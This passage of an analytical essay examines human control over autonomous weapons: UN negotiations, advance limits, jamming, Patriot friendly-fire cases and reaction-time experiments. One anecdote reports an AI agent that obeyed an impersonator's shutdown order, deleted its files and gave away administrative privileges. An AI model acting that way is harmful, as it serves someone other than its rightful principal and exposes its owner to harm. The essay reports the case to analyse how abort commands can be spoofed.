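At the same session, delegates discussed stronger wording, under which people would keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. Its delegate said that air defence threats may arrive within seconds, and that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in that time (United Nations).

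Singapore therefore accepts the critics' main claim about hurried vetoes. Critics conclude from it that a state should not rely on such a veto to make a weapon acceptable, while Singapore concludes that an international text should not demand an intervention nobody can carry out. The two positions are compatible if people exercise control before the attack, by choosing where the weapon operates and what it may hit. Bangladesh worried that accepting such indirect control could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

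The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, presented it the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He described a requirement for control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them, but did not mention deactivation. Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The December clause is therefore evidence only of what states discussed, not of what they finally accepted.

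Even the word order was contentious. Israel argued that "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous human control over a weapon, and supported "control and human judgment" instead. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. Türkiye used Israel's preferred order when it commented on the text a few hours before adoption. It stated for the record that it understood the text not to require constant direct human control or create new legal obligations. It also understood one measure to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised (United Nations).

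The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, Anews reported. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

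The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (Anews). At the September meeting, Russia argued that humanitarian law already applied fully to these weapons and that it had seen no convincing case for further restrictions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. The United States also maintains that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, and has previously favoured a voluntary code of conduct.

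These objections have some force. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions apply whether a person or a machine selects the target. Even Amoroso and colleagues think that existing law can already support a demand for meaningful control over software that recommends targets. A treaty that required live intervention in every engagement could rule out defences that protect ships' crews. But if states may choose their own forms of control, they can count a two-second veto as control, and the general duties set no minimum for the time or information an operator needs.

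The talks still reach decisions by consensus under the new mandate. Geith (2026) finds in *Lowest Common Denominator* that several great powers have consistently opposed new rules on these weapons, while weaker states have formed coalitions to increase their influence. He argues that this combination hinders the mutual concessions that a consensus rule normally encourages. The experts are due to make their recommendation in 2028.

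## The case for limits set in advance and stops made by the machine

Singapore's argument in Geneva leads to the third view of the human stop, which holds that if people cannot decide well in a few seconds, they should decide earlier, when there is time to study a map, ask a lawyer and test the weapon. Those decisions are built into the weapon as limits, and if an attack has to stop partway, the weapon stops itself when it reaches one.

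Railways already use limits set in advance. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a regulator can set a speed limit low enough for the brakes to be adequate. Supporters of advance limits treat an operator's reaction time like braking time. Since they cannot make people think faster, they would restrict the weapon so that less depends on the operator's speed.

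### Deciding before launch

Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon indirectly and before the moment of attack. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine or fires long-range artillery cannot change what happens at impact, yet few people think these weapons are outside human control. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

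One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when enemy tanks may be moving but farmers are probably not working. The commander can also program it to deactivate an hour after launch.

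Tight limits on the area and duration of a weapon's search reduce the chance of a surprise. Suppose civilians enter a combat area at random, with an average of *r* arrivals per square kilometre per hour, while a weapon searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours.

**chance of at least one arrival = 1 − e^(−r × A × T)**

If one person arrives in each square kilometre every two hours, the chance that someone will arrive during a search of one square kilometre is 39 per cent for an hour's search and 8 per cent for a ten-minute search. For the drone in the earlier example, which searched a five-kilometre square for 30 minutes, an arrival would be almost certain. These figures assume that civilians arrive at random. In practice, they flee in groups along the same roads, often because of the fighting, so a commander's estimate of *r* may be least accurate when it matters most.

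Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has proposed a document for recording such decisions. *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* (Devitt, 2023) takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that they may later be too ill to discuss. An *advance control directive* would govern a weapon during a specified period when people cannot intervene, for example because it is out of contact or acts too fast for anyone to follow.

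The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow simulations of fast weapons to examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as undersea surveillance craft, to keep people's attention. The directive would describe the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also name who is responsible for each function and require the weapon to keep records for later review. In Devitt's view, a commander who signed on the basis of partial or misleading information could not be morally responsible for the result.

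Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Extensive evidence shows that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses change in ways nobody discussed. She also cites the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan reaches with certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not deviate from them. But then the machine also cannot depart from the plan when the plan turns out to be wrong.

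The analogy has two other weaknesses. A care directive guides a relative or doctor who can interpret it, while a weapon out of contact has only its instructions. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, whereas commanders would be accepting risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them. The military version of the directive is still a proposal. Devitt uses Australia's system of weapons controls as a case study, but notes that Australia has not committed to the idea.

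### Stops that need no person

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, writes mainly about civilian AI. He calls the human at the stop point "a fragile instrument" because people follow machines' mistakes, override their correct decisions, and lose concentration when watching a process that rarely needs them. He concludes that a stop need not involve a person. Sometimes it is safest for the machine to halt itself and then call someone, or even to override the person, as some aircraft flight controls do.

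Perez shows how unreliable people can be even with a stop as simple as the red button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The danger was visible, and nobody needed permission to press the button. A weapons operator is trained and on duty, so the comparison exaggerates how often an operator would do nothing, but the operator also has far less time and much poorer evidence.

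Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. For physical harms, mostly the technical means to stop it was missing. Two language models coded the incidents. The 80 per cent figure does not measure how often stops fail, because a database of harms is likely to leave out many cases in which a stop worked. The finding about physical harms is more useful here, because it suggests that engineers have to build the stop in before anyone needs it.

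The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Perez complains that the Act does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

A safe state is hard to define for a weapon in the air. If a drone cuts its motor over a town, it still falls with a live warhead. To stop safely, the drone needs somewhere to go, enough battery to get there and a fuze it can disarm. Some space rockets destroy themselves automatically when they leave a safe corridor, but they fly over areas that officials have cleared beforehand.

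### Jamming and imitation

Advance limits appeal to armed forces partly because an enemy may block a live abort channel or send false commands over it. The effect of blocking the channel depends on what the weapon does when it receives no signal.

| Arrangement | If the enemy jams the link | If the enemy imitates the command |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon turns back unless ordered on | Attack ends | Attack may continue without authority |
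| Weapon continues unless recalled | Attack continues and nobody can stop it | Attack ends |
| Weapon has no link, only built-in limits | No effect | No command to imitate |

A drone that turns back when it loses its link gives the enemy an easy defence, because a jammer can then cause false aborts all along the front. If the drone carries on instead, its operator cannot abort the mission under jamming, which is common in modern war.

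Impersonation can be easy. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. Military links should have much better identity checks, but an enemy may capture equipment or steal the codes.

Invented figures can illustrate how much those checks matter. Suppose that five in every 1,000 drone attacks are mistaken, and that a live link lets operators stop half of them. If the enemy can forge the stop command in one attack out of ten, the force loses about 100 sound attacks out of every 1,000 to prevent two or three mistaken ones. If better codes reduce successful forgeries to one in 1,000, it loses about one. Giving each drone its own code would help, because an enemy who stole one code could then stop only one drone.

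An enemy can also interfere with a machine that stops itself. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An enemy who got into a drone's software could likewise remove the drone's limits or make it give up every attack.

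### Bombers and missiles

Nuclear planners faced the same choice during the Cold War. Under *positive control*, a remote form of consent control, American bombers that took off on a warning flew towards the enemy but turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. Commanders could launch the bombers before an attack destroyed them and still have time to find out whether the warning was real.

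Commanders could not recall a ballistic missile after launch. A commander who discovered five minutes into a half-hour flight that the warning was false could not stop the missile in the remaining 25 minutes.

The usual argument against including a recall system is that an enemy who stole a single shared code could destroy an entire retaliatory force in flight. A receiver would also add another part that could fail or respond to the wrong signal. Separate, well-protected codes reduce the danger from theft but not from a faulty receiver, and even a small chance of losing the whole force matters to a country that relies on retaliation to deter attack. The argument for recall is that a nuclear launch made in error would be the worst possible missed abort, so stopping even one would justify the system.

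The other reason is that an opponent that knows an attack can be called off may doubt that the attacker will go through with it, or may stall in the hope of a recall. This argument is strongest for retaliation, which is meant to look inevitable. It is much weaker when a government wants an opponent to back down, because the opponent has little reason to do so if the attack will arrive anyway. Bombers that could turn round let a government offer, even after take-off, to call off the attack if the opponent backed down.

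Under positive control, an enemy that blocked the order to continue could prevent retaliation, so commanders needed very reliable communications. Positive control also depended on long flights. A small drone may reach its target within minutes, which leaves its operators in much the same position as a missile crew, even if the drone can turn round.

### Attacks with nobody to abort

Some drones in Ukraine now appear to attack without a working link to an operator. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones there are increasingly able to choose targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. No one can abort such an attack after the drone loses contact.

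The earliest case comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center. In an account New Scientist published on 10 June 2026, he described a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. They were set to destroy whatever their recognition software found in a given area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had killed a few soldiers and destroyed a truck.

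No video of the attack exists, so the evidence is Kokhanovskyy's word and what those crews saw. Toggweiler adds in *Ukraine* that Kokhanovskyy was not present and that outsiders cannot check his claims. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still described the test with the words "if confirmed". Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave the account some support when he told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He may have meant the same test.

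Ukrainian policy is also not entirely clear. Glavcom reports that the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and quotes an officer from an uninvolved unit who said his soldiers always keep an operator in the loop. But Fedorov also said that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Either the ban has exceptions or the government has begun to relax it.

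The 2024 test may not have been the first of its kind. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". According to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021), the panel's report did not make clear whether the drones had killed anyone.

The evidence is better for a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the final target. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the software could recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded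 near people sheltering below.

Ukrainian officials said that none of the half-dozen or so drones in the group had emitted any radio traffic. Investigators recovered unencrypted computer modules holding terrain images and code that listed the kinds of object to attack, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the modules. Apart from Nvidia's confirmation, almost all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* shows. Another Russian drone, the V2U, also seems designed to work without an operator. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that it lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control it.

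Both attacks had limits set in advance. The Ukrainian drones were restricted to an area but could destroy anything they recognised there. The Russian drone was given a petrol station and a list of objects, which directed it at fuel tanks near people's homes. Advance limits protect civilians only if the commander chooses them for that purpose. Wood explicitly assumes that commanders and governments act in good faith, which they may not do in a war.

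It is unclear whether an abort option would have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia. They died because the drone flew badly, not because it had targeted them. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the building, but a stop command in the last second would have left an armed drone falling into the same street. The defenders have since propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to try to confuse the software's image recognition (Tom's Hardware).

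### What advance limits cannot foresee

A commander who sets limits in advance cannot know who will surrender later. Wood's anti-tank weapon uses radar and sensors for sound and vibration, so it would not detect that a crew was climbing out with their hands up. Engineers could add a camera and train the software to recognise surrender, but enemy soldiers might then fake surrender to stop attacks. People could die if the software missed a real surrender or accepted a fake one.

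A civilian's arrival raises the same difficulty, and Wood discusses a similar case. He imagines that he can set his office thermostat only in the morning, and a colleague who could become ill in the cold visits later that day. The thermostat lowers the temperature. Wood thinks the thermostat is still under his control and that he is at fault for failing to consider the visit.

His answer establishes who is responsible, but the colleague is still cold. Wood's critics want control that can still prevent the harm after circumstances change. If nobody could have foreseen the visit, it is also hard to blame Wood.

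In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that the law has the same gap. Once an enemy has jammed a drone, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability. The operators in Zaporizhzhia, he writes, "selected a target category, not a victim". He thinks a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while out of contact is unlikely to face prosecution, because international criminal law requires intent. He wants enforceable duties on states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

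Weapons that keep learning in the field, which Wood excludes from his argument, would make advance limits even less reliable. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification means less once a weapon's behaviour can change after testing. She wants limits on where and when such weapons operate, but also reliable ways to intervene and deactivate them. Her proposal would therefore keep the live communications link that jamming threatens.

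A machine could also be designed to refuse some orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a drone might in principle refuse to attack a house after its camera detected children. This goes further than stopping at a boundary, because the software would have to evaluate the order itself.

Commanders have reasons to resist weapons that can refuse to take part in an operation. They could not plan around a possible refusal, and an enemy who learned what triggers one could trigger it deliberately. If the commander can override the refusal, it becomes a hold, and a person must again decide in a hurry. If not, whoever wrote the software has a veto over the commander. When that is a private supplier, this raises the same dispute that Anthropic and the Pentagon had over who may restrict a model's use.

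A narrower version would let the weapon stop an attack only under conditions the commander had seen and accepted beforehand, such as a target inside the grounds of a listed hospital. Commanders could account for those conditions in their plans, and an enemy would find this version harder to exploit. But it would not protect a clinic that had opened in a school a week earlier and was not yet listed.

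## Can an operator recognise an error and stop in time?

Supporters of advance limits assume that an operator with only seconds to spare will usually fail to stop a mistaken attack. To stop one, the operator has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, and act before the point of no return. People are very quick at the last step but much worse at the first two, although a shortage of time explains less of the failure than one might expect.

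### How fast a person can stop

Psychologists measure the last step with the stop-signal task. A volunteer presses a key whenever a shape appears on a screen. On some trials a tone follows the shape, and the volunteer must try not to press. In 1984 Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed that the outcome depends on a race inside the person. A "go" process starts with the shape and ends with the key press, while a "stop" process starts with the tone. The volunteer stops in time if the stop process finishes first:

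**delay before the tone + stopping time < time to press**

A successful stop produces no movement to measure, so researchers need a mathematical model to estimate the stopping time, as *On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (2014) explains. A common method is to vary the delay between the shape and the tone until volunteers stop on half the trials. If that delay is 280 milliseconds and they normally press after 500, their stopping time is about 220 milliseconds. Healthy young adults typically need between 200 and 250.

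Suppose the tone comes 200 milliseconds after the shape. The stop process finishes at 420 milliseconds, 80 before the volunteer would have pressed. If the tone comes at 350 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 570, which is 70 too late. Pressing times vary from trial to trial, so there is no sharp cutoff. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the volunteer stops about 79 per cent of the time with the early tone and 24 per cent with the late one. Logan and Irwin state the general rule that people are more likely to stop when the signal comes sooner or when their response is slower.

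The model fits a soldier squeezing a trigger or an operator about to approve a launch, because each has to cancel a movement of their own. Under veto control, the machine is already carrying out the attack and the operator stops it by *making* a movement. The race is then between the machine's countdown and everything the operator has to do:

**noticing time + judging time + acting time < veto window**

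The operator on the imaginary warship had a window of 18 seconds. Suppose noticing the alert takes four seconds, judging the track takes 15 and pressing the button takes one. The operator is two seconds late, and would still be one second late if pressing the button took no time. If a flight schedule on the same screen cut the judging time to ten seconds, the operator would finish with three seconds to spare. Pressing the button becomes the limiting step only when the window shrinks to a second or so, as it might for a Phalanx crew facing a fast missile.

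The laboratory task also leaves out most of the difficulty, which is recognising the error. Participants hear a tone that is easy to detect and always means "stop", but an operator gets no such signal when a radar system misclassifies a jet as a missile.

Operators can take far longer to work out what has gone wrong than any veto window allows. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had reacted, but nobody had dealt with the cause. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. A repair tag hid the first valve's indicator light, the second valve's light had failed, and the control room had about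 2,000 alarms.

An operator aborting an attack has an easier task than those engineers, who had to find the fault before they could fix it. The operator needs only enough doubt to press a stop button. But the organisation must let its operators act on doubt, and the US Army had trained its missile crews to do the opposite.

### A minute to decide

Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in incidents that tested both consent and veto control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot's semi-automatic mode gives the crew consent control and its automatic mode gives them a veto. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight. The Army asked the US Army Research Laboratory, where John Hawley was an engineering psychologist, to find out why the shootdowns happened. Hawley had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

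The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a human had to approve each engagement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's finding that the radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly towards the battery. The battery crew's equipment sent a signal asking the object to identify itself as a friend but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

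Nearly everything the crew could see supported the mistaken identification. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification signal, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

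The British board put the time available at about one minute, whereas ARI used a figure of less than ten seconds in arguing for a five-second minimum. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also mentions the shorter figure in passing. The two figures may have different starting points. The British figure seems more reliable, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

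If the crew did have a minute, they had more than three times as long as the operator on the imaginary warship and still made the wrong choice. The board believed the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing, because its flight path was changing. On that view, they needed only to wait, even if they couldn't recognise the aircraft as a Tornado. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, because they appeared to be its target.

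### An order that started an attack

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any further launch. Hawley reports that they told batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode without firing. In effect, this added a hold to a system that would otherwise fire unless an operator vetoed the launch.

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it came off standby. The interceptor flew to where the false track had led it, searched for a target with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

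The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He thought that someone still had to approve a launch, when in fact the batteries would fire unless someone stopped them. Greater skill at identifying aircraft would not have corrected this mistake. The Pentagon's rule on console design now guards against it.

The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board concluded that they had enough evidence to do so, and recommended a formal reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The track they saw was of a missile that did not exist, so it could not have shown them a threat to the aircraft. At best, they could have realised that the track was false. Even if the board was right, the pilot died although the crew had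 a working abort option and enough evidence to use it.

### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot had been a substantial success against the missiles it was meant to stop. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or casualties. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successful and the ninth as probably successful.

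However, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Hawley notes that American batteries made only 11 engagements. Two of these, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The record looks excellent when those two shootdowns are measured against all coalition sorties, at about one in 20,000.

The share of alarms that are false matters more to an operator than the share of flights the computer misidentifies. Suppose a computer mistakes one friendly flight in 20,500 for a missile and never misses a real missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, it will raise two false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who has heard that the computer is wrong less than 0.005 per cent of the time will see little reason to question an alarm, although nearly one in five is false.

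Under the inequality for firing by default, two false alarms among the same 11 mean that firing without a check does less expected harm only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Two shootdowns are too few to estimate that threshold reliably.

The number of false alarms that crews correctly ignored is unknown. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, said the operators were seeing incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles (*Patriot = H.A.L.?*, 2004). If he was right, some crews must have recognised false tracks and held their fire. Counting only the shootdowns therefore understates both how often the computer was wrong and how often operators caught its errors.

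The Defense Science Board blamed three shortcomings: identification equipment that had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, weak data links between air-defence systems, and an operating protocol it described as "largely automatic". The protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with so much friendly air traffic. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. It also recommended better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would leave operators fewer errors to catch.

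### What training can and cannot fix

The general who commissioned Hawley's study described an operator's working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of work. They lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and because the computer does the routine tasks, they become less familiar with the system and less able to spot something odd. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode it is in.

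Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says prewar tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but that this information did not reach operator training. The Army had concentrated on drills, and it put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

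Better training should therefore help, but the results were disappointing for years. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a coordination centre meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley's team found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. A decade later Hawley wrote that similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

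These tests leave open whether training can work, because the crews in 2006 had not met their training objectives, and by 2017 the Army had changed the content of its courses without making them much longer. Hawley believes operators need difficult practice cases and enough time in the job to learn when to trust the computer. He points to aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control as places where people remain alert to rare failures. But he admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon.

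He also doesn't want people to approve every shot, because he thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who intervened too closely. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries didn't fire again in that war, so there were no more friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot launches. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the new rule would probably have caused false aborts if Iraq had fired more of them.

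*Machine Failing* (2024) places the main failure even earlier, arguing that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. The Patriot shootdowns are one of its four cases. The Tornado case fits this argument because the criteria were already too broad and the codes already missing before the crew sat down. An operator's veto was then supposed to make up for both problems.

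### Fifteen seconds against four

An experiment can show what the same people do when they have more time, which an accident cannot. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. Each scenario described the risks to civilians, allied troops and infrastructure, and in some blocks an AI system then recommended a decision. Participants had 15 seconds to choose in half the blocks and four in the rest.

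The scenarios were of three kinds. In some, an attack was clearly justified and endangered no civilians. In others, it was clearly wrong, because there were no enemies or the likely harm outweighed the military benefit. In the morally hard scenarios, an attack offered a military advantage but put civilians or infrastructure at high risk, and holding back could also lead to allied deaths.

| Measure | Condition | Result |
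|---|---|---|
| Share of scenarios attacked | Attack clearly justified | 95.8% |
| | Attack clearly wrong | 1.8% |
| | Morally hard | 60.3% |
| Sense of responsibility, from −100 to 100 | Without AI advice | 75.2 |
| | With AI advice | 69.1 |
| | 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| | 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Salatino and colleagues expected the shorter deadline to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions. They report no such effect on how often participants attacked, only the large difference between the kinds of scenario. The deadline did make participants feel less responsible, particularly in the morally hard cases, where the average rating fell from 73.8 to 70.3. That drop is statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. The researchers see it as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance, but people can feel slightly less responsible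 without changing their decisions.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint with the same kind of task, tested for overreliance more directly by making some of the AI's advice obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect, at least in this kind of task.

The choice of scenarios is another reason to think that more than speed was involved. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers sorted 128 situations into easy and hard ones. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in the hard ones, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would. In those 15, the second group chose to attack 20 per cent of the time. If the published experiment used the same 15, its participants attacked three times as often. Since the deadline had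 no reported effect, the officers' greater experience is one possible explanation for the difference.

Both experiments also leave out the first step in stopping, which is noticing that something may be wrong. Participants saw a prompt to make a decision every few seconds, along with the relevant facts. A Patriot operator may wait all day for a single alarm, and then has to suspect that the facts on the screen are wrong. The experiments also used a small sample of mostly young people who knew that nobody would be hurt. The published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks included only about 28 of the 36 participants, so that analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of time.

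In other tasks, time pressure has made people miss more of an automated system's errors. Salatino and colleagues summarise an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25. In an experiment by Rieger and Manzey (2022), participants looked for dangerous objects in X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or nine seconds per image. Time pressure affected their performance with or without a computer's recommendation, and they agreed with many incorrect recommendations.

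A plausible explanation is that extra time helps when the operator has something to work out. People comparing several vehicles or searching a cluttered image can benefit from another ten seconds, but people who have already read that an attack will probably kill civilians may gain little. Whether extra time helps an operator looking at a mistaken radar track may depend on whether there is a flight plan or a second sensor to check.

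### Withholding a shot

For a soldier with a rifle the times are much shorter, and the time needed to stop the hand can be the limiting factor. The race model shows why habit is dangerous here. Suppose a soldier has been firing at a succession of hostile targets and now shoots 350 milliseconds after a target appears, instead of 500. If stopping still takes 220 milliseconds, the soldier has 130 milliseconds to recognise a friend, less than half the previous 280.

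Software that labels people and objects in a soldier's view might speed up recognition. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* notes that little empirical evidence supports the assumption that such labels reduce errors. A soldier who sees a wrong "hostile" label may also start to fire sooner, before looking closely at the person, and would then have only a fraction of a second to cancel the shot.

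These findings apply less directly to someone supervising a missile battery. A supervisor with 18 seconds has time to reconsider and does not have to cancel a movement that has already begun. The findings apply more directly under consent control, when an operator has approved ten real alarms in a row and is reaching for the button again.

### Choosing and stopping

Much of this evidence comes from people who made a yes/no choice before anything had happened. Only some of the cases tested an abort.

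| Case | What the person could do | If the person did nothing | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-signal task | Cancel a key press | The press went ahead | A real stop, on a clear signal |
| Tornado | Approve a launch or refuse it | No launch | Mainly consent control |
| F/A-18 | Halt an automatic engagement or abort the missile | The attack went ahead | Veto control |
| Brussels drone task | Attack or refrain | The next scenario began | A yes/no choice |

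The luggage and vehicle experiments also asked participants to make a choice about advice. None of these experiments had participants do the same task once under consent control and once under veto control, so they cannot show which arrangement makes people better at recognising mistakes. The two Patriot cases cannot show this either, because the crews faced different errors and had different information.

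Even if people recognised mistakes equally well under consent and veto control, the results would differ, because running out of time stops the attack under consent control and lets it proceed under veto control. Suppose an operator reviews 200 drone attacks, half of them sound and half mistaken, and always judges correctly but responds too late to one in ten. Consent control would prevent all the mistaken attacks but also ten sound ones, while veto control would allow all the sound attacks but also ten mistaken ones. In the Brussels task, a participant who was too slow moved on to the next scenario, which in effect made every late response a decision not to attack, whereas a drone already on its way would have continued towards the target.

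## Does the option to abort make it easier to start?

A commander who can still call off an attack has good reason to order it on weaker evidence than one who cannot, provided the abort works about as well as the commander thinks. If the commander overrates it, having an abort can lead to more wrong attacks than having none. No published experiment seems to have tested whether officers accept weaker evidence when they can abort, so the evidence comes from consumer choices, road safety and simulated attacks that did not vary the abort option.

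### When a lower bar is rational

Let *p* be the chance that a target is valid, *B* the benefit of attacking a valid target, and *H* the harm of attacking an invalid one. Without an abort, an attack does more good than harm on average when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, which means

**p > H / (B + H)**

Now suppose that an abort catches a share *q* of the wrong attacks. Only the rest do any harm, so the threshold becomes

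**p > (1 − q)H / (B + (1 − q)H)**

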